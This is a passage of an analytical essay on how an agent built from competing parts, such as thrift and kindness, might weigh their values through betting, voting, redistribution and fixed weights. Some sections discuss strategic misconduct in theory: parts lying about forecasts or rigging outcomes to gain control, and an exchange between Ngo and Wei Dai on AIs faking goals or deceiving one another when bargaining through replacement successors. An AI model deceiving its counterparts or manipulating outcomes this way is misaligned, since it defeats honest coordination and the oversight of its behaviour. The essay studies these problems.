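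Sudhir also says that Ngo confuses outcomes with the mechanisms that produce them. A weighted sum of utilities describes an outcome, and a group can reach that outcome without asking its parts for their utilities. A market does so through trade when it has perfect competition, equal information and no transaction costs. Sudhir would therefore define agents made of parts by whether they reach Pareto efficient outcomes. Internal friction, such as transaction costs, would make a group less like a single agent.

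The objection shows that one of these designs can't be better than another because it is more honest. But Sudhir's alternative is awkward when parts disagree about facts, because by Critch's theorem a policy that is Pareto optimal by the parts' own beliefs has to move weight towards the better forecaster. Fixed weights would then count as friction, and an agent that stopped forecasts about rain from changing how much kindness counts would be less of an agent. Anyone who discounts unanimous agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs has a reason to resist this conclusion.

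Ngo gave a different kind of answer to another critic, who argued that merging agents would always want an efficient outcome. In theory, a couple might do best if one partner made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes. Few people would accept this, because nothing would ensure that the decision-maker stayed considerate. Instead, each partner keeps some power and both accept some inefficiency, as democracies do. The same reasoning applies to kindness, which may fare better with a half share of the vote that can't be lost to thrift than with a bet that looks slightly favourable today.

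### When forecasting profits buy votes

Voting separates values from forecasts only if success at forecasting can't buy votes. Ngo has also sketched a toy model of a rational agent in which it can buy them. Traders inside the agent earn currency by predicting what the agent will observe, and by taking actions that bring reward or improve the prospects of reward. They spend it on control of the agent's next few actions, on computation, and on votes about what deserves reward.

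Suppose thrift and kindness each spend a tenth of their wealth on votes every day. Both shrink in the same proportion, so after 100 typical days the bets on rain still leave thrift 7.5 times as rich as kindness, and it buys 7.5 times as many votes. The election therefore doesn't change the result. Ngo likewise concludes that, in the model generally, the traders that earn most from predictions or actions dominate its values.

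Ngo expects these traders to favour values stated in the concepts they already use, because working with a second set of concepts takes more computing. A kind trader that is rewarded for predicting payments and deliveries can judge "more money reaches poor families" with little extra computing. To judge "fewer people are lonely", it would have to build a new model of loneliness. The agent might stay generous but come to define generosity as money delivered. This kind of change may help when the old concept was a bad one. A wish to keep people's bodily humours in balance does little good, and an agent that predicts illness with better concepts would restate it as a wish for health. But loneliness is real, and traders might ignore it only because it doesn't help them predict anything they are rewarded for predicting.

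Two critics of the model saw ways for traders to abuse it. A trader that can both act and bet might create chaos that only it could predict. For instance, Thrift could hide the agent's keys and win a bet that the agent would be late. Or a rich trader could stay rich by voting to reward something it finds easy. Ngo replied that other traders would compete for easy rewards and push up the price of the actions that earn them, so the rich trader would need a task that only it could do. Ngo accepted that people get caught in such loops, as when members of a cult look only for evidence that the cult is right. Ngo thinks the model should make these loops unlikely but can't rule them out.

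One of Ngo's suggestions is that votes should have diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting. One vote then costs one token, two cost four and three cost nine, so a trader's votes grow with the square root of what it spends. Thrift's lead of 7.5 to 1 in wealth becomes a lead of 2.7 to 1 in votes, and after 300 days its lead of 420 to 1 becomes about 20 to 1. Kindness still declines to the same point, but takes twice as long to get there. A cap on influence, like the one in the bounded inductive agents, would do more to limit this decline.

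Quadratic voting also gives traders a reason to split up. A trader with 100 tokens can buy 10 votes, while four traders with 25 tokens each can buy 20 between them. Thrift could get around the rule by dividing into a part that saves for holidays, a part that saves for repairs, and so on. Traders would likewise lose votes by merging, which Ngo's model otherwise encourages.

### Limits on how much a part can lose

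Another approach lets weight follow forecasts but slows or limits the loss of weight. Many gamblers and investors use fractional Kelly betting, staking only a fixed fraction of what the full Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these bettors behave like full Kelly bettors whose beliefs lie between their own opinion and the market's. If thrift and kindness both bet half as much as before, at a price of 55% thrift bets as if the chance of rain were 57.5%, and kindness as if it were 52.5%. A wet day now multiplies the ratio of thrift's wealth to kindness's by 1.095 instead of 1.2.

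Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, explains half-Kelly betting by splitting the bettor's money evenly between two agents, one that trusts the bettor's own opinion and one that defers to the market and doesn't bet. If the opinion turns out to be right, a Bayesian would trust the first agent more the next day, but a half-Kelly bettor splits the money evenly again. Garrabrant describes this as a transfer of wealth from the first agent to the second, and thinks it reasonable for someone who doesn't fully trust their own reasoning.

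With half-Kelly bets, thrift's share reaches about 71% after 100 typical days and about 91% after 300, compared with 88% and 99.8% with full Kelly bets. The agent's forecast also improves more slowly, reaching about 57.1% after 100 days and 59.1% after 300. Kindness still eventually loses its whole share, because even a belief halfway between 50% and the market price is less accurate than thrift's. A designer would also have to impose half-Kelly bets on thrift, because its forecast for rain is correct and it could grow faster by staking the full amount.

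Redistribution can stop the decline altogether. In the fixed-share rule, which the computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth devised for combining forecasts, every participant pays a small tax after each round and receives an equal share of the proceeds. As *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) sets it out, with a tax rate of a and d participants, the rule is

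new weight = a/d + (1 − a) × weight after the bets

With two parts and a 2% tax, each part's new weight is 0.01 + 0.98 × its weight after the bets. Suppose the agent adopts this rule after 300 days of ordinary betting, when kindness has 0.24% of the wealth, and the next five days are fairly typical.

| Day | Weather | Kindness's share in the morning | After the bets | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
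| 301 | Wet | 0.24% | 0.20% | 1.19% |
| 302 | Wet | 1.19% | 1.00% | 1.98% |
| 303 | Dry | 1.98% | 2.46% | 3.41% |
| 304 | Wet | 3.41% | 2.86% | 3.80% |
| 305 | Dry | 3.80% | 4.71% | 5.61% |

On day 301, kindness loses 0.04 percentage points on its bets and gains one point from the tax. As its share grows, it has more to lose on wet days and receives less from redistribution, until the two effects balance. In the long run its share averages about 35% and usually stays between 10% and 70%. The rule guarantees only a much lower minimum. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), which uses the rule to choose between investment strategies, gives this minimum as the tax rate divided by the number of participants, or 1% here. Kindness stays far above it because its forecasts are only slightly wrong. A part that made enormous errors every day would stay close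 to 1%.

People who combine forecasts normally use the rule to improve accuracy. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applies it to forecasts of hard drive failures and notes that without redistribution the weights can concentrate on a single forecaster. Easley and colleagues' small addition to Bayes' rule guards against the same problem, but it shrinks over time, so it would not keep the weight on kindness anywhere near a third.

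If the best forecaster never changes, however, the tax makes the agent's beliefs worse. Because kindness keeps about a third of the wealth, the forecast of rain averages about 56.5% and never settles at 60%. The agent could avoid this by keeping separate accounts for forecasts and values, and taxing only the values account. The forecast would then approach 60% while kindness kept about a third of the say over money.

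The tax rate sets how much forecasting counts. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that a rate of zero gives ordinary Bayesian mixing and a rate of 100% gives fixed weights. Between these extremes, a 0.2% tax would leave kindness with an average weight of about 12%, and a 10% tax with about 46%. The mathematics of forecasting doesn't determine the right rate for values. The rule also protects parts regardless of what they value, so a cruel part with a poor forecasting record would receive as much from the tax as kindness would.

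| Rule | Kindness's weight after 100 typical days | After 300 typical days |
|---|---|---|
| Weight equals wealth | 12% | 0.2% |
| Wealth buys votes at quadratic prices | 27% | 5% |
| Half-Kelly betting | 29% | 9% |
| Full Kelly betting with a 2% tax | About a third | About a third |
| Fixed value weights | 50% | 50% |

### A market for what should be

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Ngo's proposal, suggested replacing the vote with a second market. The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, which can describe an agent's preferences with two probability distributions over the same events: ordinary probability and what Nesov calls "shouldness". Dividing an event's shouldness by its probability gives its expected utility. Lee and colleagues use a single distribution as both forecast and goal, whereas Nesov's agent would have a separate market for each.

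Suppose giving the ten pounds and saving it each have a probability of 50%, while giving has a shouldness of 60% and saving has a shouldness of 40%. Dividing shouldness by probability gives an expected utility of 1.2 for giving and 0.8 for saving, so the agent prefers to give. Kindness could trade very badly in the market for rain and still keep the shouldness of giving at 60% in the market for shouldness, as long as winnings from one market couldn't pay for trades in the other.

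The two markets can't run independently, though. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the weather, and both markets put rain at 55%. Wet and dry days then each have an expected utility of 1. If the first market moves to the true chance of 60% and the second stays at 55%, the expected utility of a wet day falls to 0.55/0.60, or 0.92, and that of a dry day rises to 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. The agent now prefers dry days only because it has learned they are less common. To keep the agent's values unchanged, the second market would have to move to 60% as well. Its traders would need to follow the weather forecast closely, so forecasting skill would still matter in the market that was supposed to exclude it.

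Bets on shouldness are also hard to settle. Nesov suggests settling them by whatever the coalition of parts eventually agrees on, and admits that this is somewhat circular. If thrift buys shares in "the agent should save", it gains a reason to make sure that the agent ends up agreeing, which becomes easier as thrift gets richer. Endorsement has the same circularity, since the parts that have already gained weight approve of having gained it. Nesov replies that logical induction has similar problems, since some of its statements may never be proved. But traders in shouldness can affect what the coalition decides, while traders in logical induction can't affect which theorems are provable.

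### Who sets the first shares

All of these designs need a starting division of votes or weight. In Hanson's version, citizens keep the votes they already have, but no register lists which parts of a mind are voters. Giving each part an equal share is not neutral, because the result depends on how someone counts the parts. If kindness to friends and kindness to strangers count as two parts and thrift counts as one, kindness starts with two thirds of the votes.

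Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by tying delegates to credence. If a person has 90% credence in utilitarianism, it gets 90 of the 100 delegates, whether the person thinks of it as one theory or ten varieties. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a similar rule for charity, in which donors divide their gifts in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each cause. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But credence suits theories that could be true or false, whereas thrift and kindness are motives, and a person who wonders how much to care about each may not be estimating the probability of anything. Credences also change with evidence. If a person trusted a moral theory less because its supporters were bad at predicting the weather, forecasting success would again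 affect how much the theory counts, which the parliament was meant to prevent.

Ngo proposes that an agent's parts bargain over which procedure to adopt. But parts that are already powerful would do well in any bargain, as a craving would against a liking for poetry. In Ngo's toy model, evolution partly makes this choice. An inborn drive, such as the human concern with social status, is a trader that receives a subsidy regardless of how well it predicts. A designer could subsidise kindness in the same way, but would have to decide how large the subsidy should be.

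The date on which an agent adopts a rule matters as much as the rule. If the agent fixes the weights of thrift and kindness on the first day, each keeps half, but if it waits until day 300, kindness keeps almost nothing. Fixing the weights stops the rain from reducing kindness's weight any further, but it also preserves all the weight thrift has already gained because of the rain.

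## What each rule does to the stability of an agent's values

An agent that once gave money away readily hardly ever does so after 300 days of betting on rain. Whether its values were unstable depends on what was supposed to stay the same. *Stability of aims* means each part still has the same goals. *Stability of weights* means each part keeps its share of control. *Stability of policy* means the agent keeps to the plan it adopted at the start, including what the plan prescribed for later circumstances.

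Betting keeps an agent's aims and policy stable but not its weights. Kindness still ranks giving above saving on day 300. The agent also still follows the plan it could have written down on the first morning: if 60 of the first 100 days are wet, give the ten pounds away only when the gift is worth 7.5 times as much to kindness as saving is to thrift. In Critch's theorem, the parties choose the whole policy before the machine observes anything, so later shifts in weight carry out that policy rather than revise it. An agent that froze its weights on day 100 would be abandoning its plan.

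### One morning's bet

Thrift and kindness start with a weight of 0.5 each, and the agent's averaged forecast of rain is 55%. If it rains, thrift's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or 0.545. If it stays dry, thrift's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.45, or 0.444. Each part's expected weight by evening depends on whose forecast we use.

| Forecast used | Chance of rain | Thrift's expected weight | Kindness's expected weight |
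|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average | 55% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Thrift's | 60% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Kindness's | 50% | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The agent expects no change in its parts' weights under its averaged forecast. Yet each part expects to gain about half a percentage point, because it assigns a higher probability than the averaged forecast does to the weather that would raise its weight. Hart and Rinott (2020) prove in *Posterior Probabilities* that, in Bayesian updating generally, a hypothesis's expected weight stays constant under the averaged forecast and rises under the hypothesis's own forecast, unless the observation can't distinguish the hypothesis from the alternatives.

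Every part that wants more weight therefore welcomes the bet. But the two expected weights add up to 1.01, and the actual weights always add up to 1, so the parts can't both be right. In this case, thrift is right. If the true chance of rain were 55%, both would be wrong, and neither would gain on average.

Both sides of a trade can even lose if each extra unit they receive is worth less than the one before. Blume and colleagues give an example with two people with logarithmic utility. One thinks an event is 60% likely and the other thinks 40%. They trade so that each gets 60% of the goods if the outcome they think more likely happens, and 40% if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is between about 45% and 55%, both would have done better on average with an even split.

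A part may also dislike a bet if it cares about its allies. Suppose thrift, kindness to friends and kindness to strangers each have a third of the weight, and put the chance of snow at 37.5%, 50% and 75% respectively. The numbers come from an example that Hart and Rinott use as a warning. Kindness to friends expects its own weight to rise slightly, from 33.3% to 33.6%. But it thinks its ally is too confident of snow, so it expects the combined weight of the two kinds of kindness to fall from 66.7% to 65.7%. If it cares about kindness in general, it would rather not bet.

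### Fixed weights and broken plans

An agent can fix the weights of its parts' aims and still fail to keep to a plan. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a new version of the duel. As before, winning is worth 1, dying −5 and calling off the duel 0, except that the second man is reckless and values dying at 0. The second man might have a superior weapon that would guarantee his victory. He puts the chance of this at 70%, and the first man puts it at 10%.

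Suppose the two men form a group that counts their utilities equally and averages their beliefs. The group prefers not to fight, but it plans to fight if it learns that nobody has a superior weapon. In that case, applying Bayes' rule to its averaged beliefs would give the first man an 83% chance of winning, and a duel would have an expected utility of 0.08. But when the men learn that nobody has a superior weapon, each updates his own beliefs, and the group averages them again. The first man's chance of winning is now only 72% and the duel's expected utility is −0.19, so the group calls off the duel it had planned.

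Dietrich proves that a group whose preferences depend only on its members' current preferences can avoid such reversals in essentially one way. The group must add up its members' utilities with fixed weights and multiply their beliefs together, which is the logarithmic pooling that Lee and colleagues use. The theorem assumes at least three possible states of the world and mild conditions on how the group responds to its members.

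This method never changes the weights on the beliefs of thrift and kindness, so with equal weights it puts the chance of rain at 55.05% every day. The agent's plans are stable, but it never learns which part forecasts better, which is a serious drawback.

A betting market for beliefs alone avoids this drawback. In the duel, the first man gave a 90% chance that there was no superior weapon and the second gave 30%, so news that there was none would raise the weight of the first man's beliefs to three times that of the second's. The weighted average then gives the first man an 83% chance of winning, as Bayes' rule requires, and the group fights as planned. This doesn't contradict Dietrich's theorem, because the market uses past forecasts as well as current preferences. So the need for stable plans is a reason to let a forecasting record determine how much a part's beliefs count, but not how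 much its aims count.

| Rule | Weights on aims | Does the agent keep to its plan? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on weights | Change | Yes | The rain affects how much kindness counts |
| Fixed weights, beliefs averaged afresh | Fixed | Not always | The agent reverses its own decisions |
| Fixed weights, beliefs multiplied | Fixed | Yes | The agent doesn't learn which part forecasts better |
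| Fixed weights, market for beliefs | Fixed | Yes, if the parts bet honestly | The parts give up bets that they want |

### When the weights stop moving

Under the betting rule, the odds between thrift and kindness are

starting odds × (probability thrift gave to all the weather so far ÷ probability kindness gave to it)

Once the two parts make the same forecasts, each new day multiplies the odds by one, so the weights stop changing. But every earlier day stays in the formula, so a lead that one part gained while they disagreed can be permanent.

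Suppose that after 20 days someone shows kindness a barometer, and from then on it forecasts rain exactly as thrift does.

| Wet days in the first 20 | Permanent odds, thrift to kindness | Kindness's permanent weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 to 1 | 60% |
| 12 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 14 | 3.4 to 1 | 23% |

The average is 12 wet days, but there is about a 24% chance of 10 or fewer. The agent's lifelong generosity would then depend on less than three weeks of weather, and kindness could end up with much more weight even though it was the worse forecaster.

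Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, describe the general pattern for economies in which people keep their agreements. If everyone learns by Bayes' rule, and at least one person's initial beliefs allow for the truth, the weights almost surely converge to fixed values, some of which may be zero.

A change in the environment, such as a drier climate, can make the weights shift again, though a part that has fallen far behind recovers slowly. Redistributing weight speeds up recovery. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) adds a separate policy that sets, after each round, how much weight to redistribute and which forecasters get it. This is a sensible way to improve forecasts, but if the weights also governed values, whichever part controlled the policy could decide which values recovered.

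Kindness's recovery, like its decline, would have little to do with its worth. An agent that moved from a wet town to a drier one would gradually become more generous, then mean again if it moved back.

### Parts that break the agreement

A policy is stable only if the agent's parts keep following it after they lose. Critch and Russell note that a contract with built-in bets helps the parties only if they remain willing to honour it once the bets are settled. The paper leaves for future work the case where the parties keep some active control over the machine. Parts of a mind are likely to keep such control, since they don't disappear once the agent has adopted a plan.

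In Beker and Espino's model, two people share risks and bet, but either can leave for good and live on their own income. An arrangement that lasts must therefore always give each of them at least as much as leaving would. The weights follow Bayes' rule until one person's weight would fall so low that they would rather leave. The arrangement then raises that weight to the lowest level that keeps them in.

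In a simplified version of this, kindness might refuse to cooperate whenever its weight fell below 30%. If it starts at 30%, a wet day would lower it to 26%, so the agent resets it to 30%. A dry day raises it to 35%, and a wet day after that lowers it to 31%. Beker and Espino prove that when two people with fixed beliefs disagree in a similar way, both survive, whether or not their beliefs are right, and the weights never settle. The threat of leaving protects a poor forecaster, but it also rules out some bets that both sides would have wanted at the start.

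A part's protection depends on how well it could do by refusing to cooperate. Kindness might get little given away outside the agreement, so its minimum could be close to zero.

Ngo thinks broken agreements are a serious problem for merging agents, because a party that loses a bet for control has a strong incentive to break the deal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied with a way for AIs to make their commitments credible, which he credited to Tim Freeman. To prove what code it runs, an AI lets the other party help monitor the construction of a replacement. The old AI then hands all its resources to the replacement and shuts down. The replacement's code can include the agreement, and the old AI can no longer break it.

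Ngo answered that this works only if the code states the AI's goals explicitly. Watching someone build a neural network that nobody can interpret would prove little about its goals. An AI might also cheat by falsely claiming that it gets very angry without cake, then building a replacement that really does, to get a larger share. The method would then make the agreement stable by giving the parties a reason to change their goals. Dai suggested basing the bargain on each AI's original goals, as inferred from records of its training. Ngo doubted that an AI could reliably see through another AI of equal intelligence, since the other would try just as hard to deceive it. Dai replied that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings in a way that others could verify. Neither idea would help much within a human mind, because its parts can't inspect one another's code.

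Kindness can also stop its losses without breaking any agreement, by copying thrift's forecasts. The odds then stay where they are. But kindness expects a small gain each day from betting on its own forecast, so it has a reason to copy thrift only if it begins to doubt that forecast. If it avoids betting on everything it predicts badly, it can keep its false beliefs and its weight, much like the mistaken traders who survive in Coury and Sciubba's incomplete markets.

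Or kindness could misreport. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) studies forecasters who state whatever forecast they expect to bring them the most weight.

The betting rule gives parts of this kind a reason to lie. On day 100, kindness has about 12% of the weight and believes that rain is 50% likely. Given that belief, its best move is to claim that the chance is only about 18%, which raises the weight it expects to have by evening from 12.1% to 12.7%. But rain is really 60% likely, so the lie lowers kindness's average weight that evening from 11.7% to 10.9%. It also lowers the agent's forecast for the day from 58.8% to 55.1%. A part that is already losing weight may therefore speed up its own decline and make the agent's beliefs less accurate.

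*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) presents rules that give such forecasters no reason to lie and still produce good combined forecasts. A designer could use one of these rules, but Critch's theorem requires weights to follow Bayes' rule exactly, so an agent with honest parts might have to give up some of the bets that made the original policy Pareto optimal.

### A rich part that changes what pays

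In Ngo's toy model, a rich part might stay rich by voting to reward something easy. Ngo thought this would work only for a task that no other part could do, but Martin Soto, the AI researcher who raised the problem, thought no special skill was needed. If thrift has 88% of the wealth, and every part earns 5% a day on its wealth from the same easy task, thrift will still have 88% a year later, even though the other parts perform just as well.

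The only solutions Soto saw were to force the agent to explore or to give money to other parts at random. Soto found both unsatisfying, and both resemble redistribution. Ngo pointed out that other parts can still earn money by predicting what the agent observes. To stop them, the rich part would have to make the agent's life so predictable that no part could gain from forecasting, perhaps by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens. Ngo tentatively compared this to depression. Most other parts would vote against such a life, so the plan would work only for a part that already had a large share of the wealth, as thrift does with 99.8%.

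Soto also distinguished the reward that shapes an agent during training from the bargaining among its parts, which can continue afterwards. During training, an outside standard can still penalise a dominant part whose choices turn out badly. After training, there may be no such standard, and bargaining and random noise may keep shifting the weights.

### Control that makes forecasts come true

A part that controls some of the agent's actions could also win bets by causing the outcome it predicts. Suppose the thrift part hides the agent's keys and puts the chance of being late at 95%, while the kindness part, which has no information about the keys, puts it at 10%. If the agent is late, thrift's weight relative to kindness's grows by a factor of 9.5.

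Critch's formula prevents this trick because it scores each part on the probability that part assigned to the observations *given the actions the machine took*. If hiding the keys is one of those actions, kindness is scored on the probability it assigns to lateness once the keys are hidden. That would presumably also be 95%, so the weights wouldn't change. This works only if every part's actions are recorded, since a part whose actions weren't recorded could still cheat.

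Under Critch's formula, a value also gains no weight by predicting the agent's own actions. The addict's craving, which gained so much weight by predicting relapse, would gain none that way, because taking the drug is one of the agent's actions. The craving could gain weight only by predicting what follows, such as how the addict will feel the next morning.

However, a part with control can steer the agent towards things that the part predicts unusually well. Suppose thrift takes the agent to a street market every morning. Thrift correctly gives a certain cheap stall a 90% chance of being open, while kindness gives it 50%. Each visit multiplies the odds in thrift's favour by an average factor of about 1.44, so five or six visits raise them as much as 100 days of betting on rain. Kindness loses weight even though its forecasts use the agent's destination and its score takes the trip into account.

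This strategy requires a part that can choose the agent's actions for its own benefit. In Critch's setting, no party has that power after the start, because the machine follows a policy that the parties chose together. In an auction for control, the part that values thrift could win control of the agent's mornings, use them to win more bets, and spend its winnings on control of more mornings.

### Whether a reflective agent would keep the rule

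Suppose that on the first morning the agent considers how betting will affect its next decision. Tomorrow it can either make a gift worth 1.1 to kindness or save the money, which is worth 1 to thrift. With equal weights, it would make the gift. If it bets on the rain today and the day is wet, thrift's weight will rise to 0.545 and the agent will save instead, a loss of 0.05 by today's weights. If the day is dry, it will still make the gift. The bet can therefore make tomorrow's decision worse by today's weights, but can't improve it.

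An agent that judges its future by one forecast and today's weights has a reason to freeze those weights. Even though it expects no drift on average, a shift in either direction can only lead to choices it now considers worse. But the same reasoning on day 100 would also give it a reason to preserve odds of 7.5 to 1, so the weights it freezes depend on when it starts to reflect.

The single agent in Critch's proof would keep the betting rule. It doesn't know how the hidden coin landed, so it treats rain as evidence about which aim is correct, and freezing the weights would mean ignoring that evidence. Parts that each judge the rule by their own forecasts might also vote to keep it, as Alice and Bob would with the cake. So whether a reflective agent keeps the rule depends on whether it sees its weights as values it already holds, as beliefs about what it ought to value, or as stakes in a bargain.

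The agent could also reject both options and let its weights follow endorsement. The weather would then no longer affect them, but things such as new arguments, changes of mood and the company the agent keeps would. Small influences can add up here as well. Suppose the agent reviews its priorities every month, starting from its current weights, and the case for thrift is always slightly more persuasive, so each review raises the odds in thrift's favour by 5%. After about three and a half years, the odds reach 7.5 to 1, the same as after 100 typical days of rain.

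Drift may be easier to foresee when an agent weights its values by endorsement than when it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's average forecast of each future weight equals the current weight, so it can't expect a shift in a particular direction. But an agent that relies on endorsement might well predict that a year among misers will make it approve of stinginess. It could avoid the misers, or decide in advance to disregard any change in its values that they cause.

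The agent could also adopt a policy about which reasons for changing its weights to accept. For example, it might let kindness lose weight if it finds that helping people matters less to them than it had thought, but not because of rain, threats or votes bought by a rich part. Its weights could still change a lot under this policy, but only for reasons that it now considers good. The policy would be safest if the agent adopted it early, while kindness still had enough weight to keep the agent from accepting bad reasons that favor thrift.
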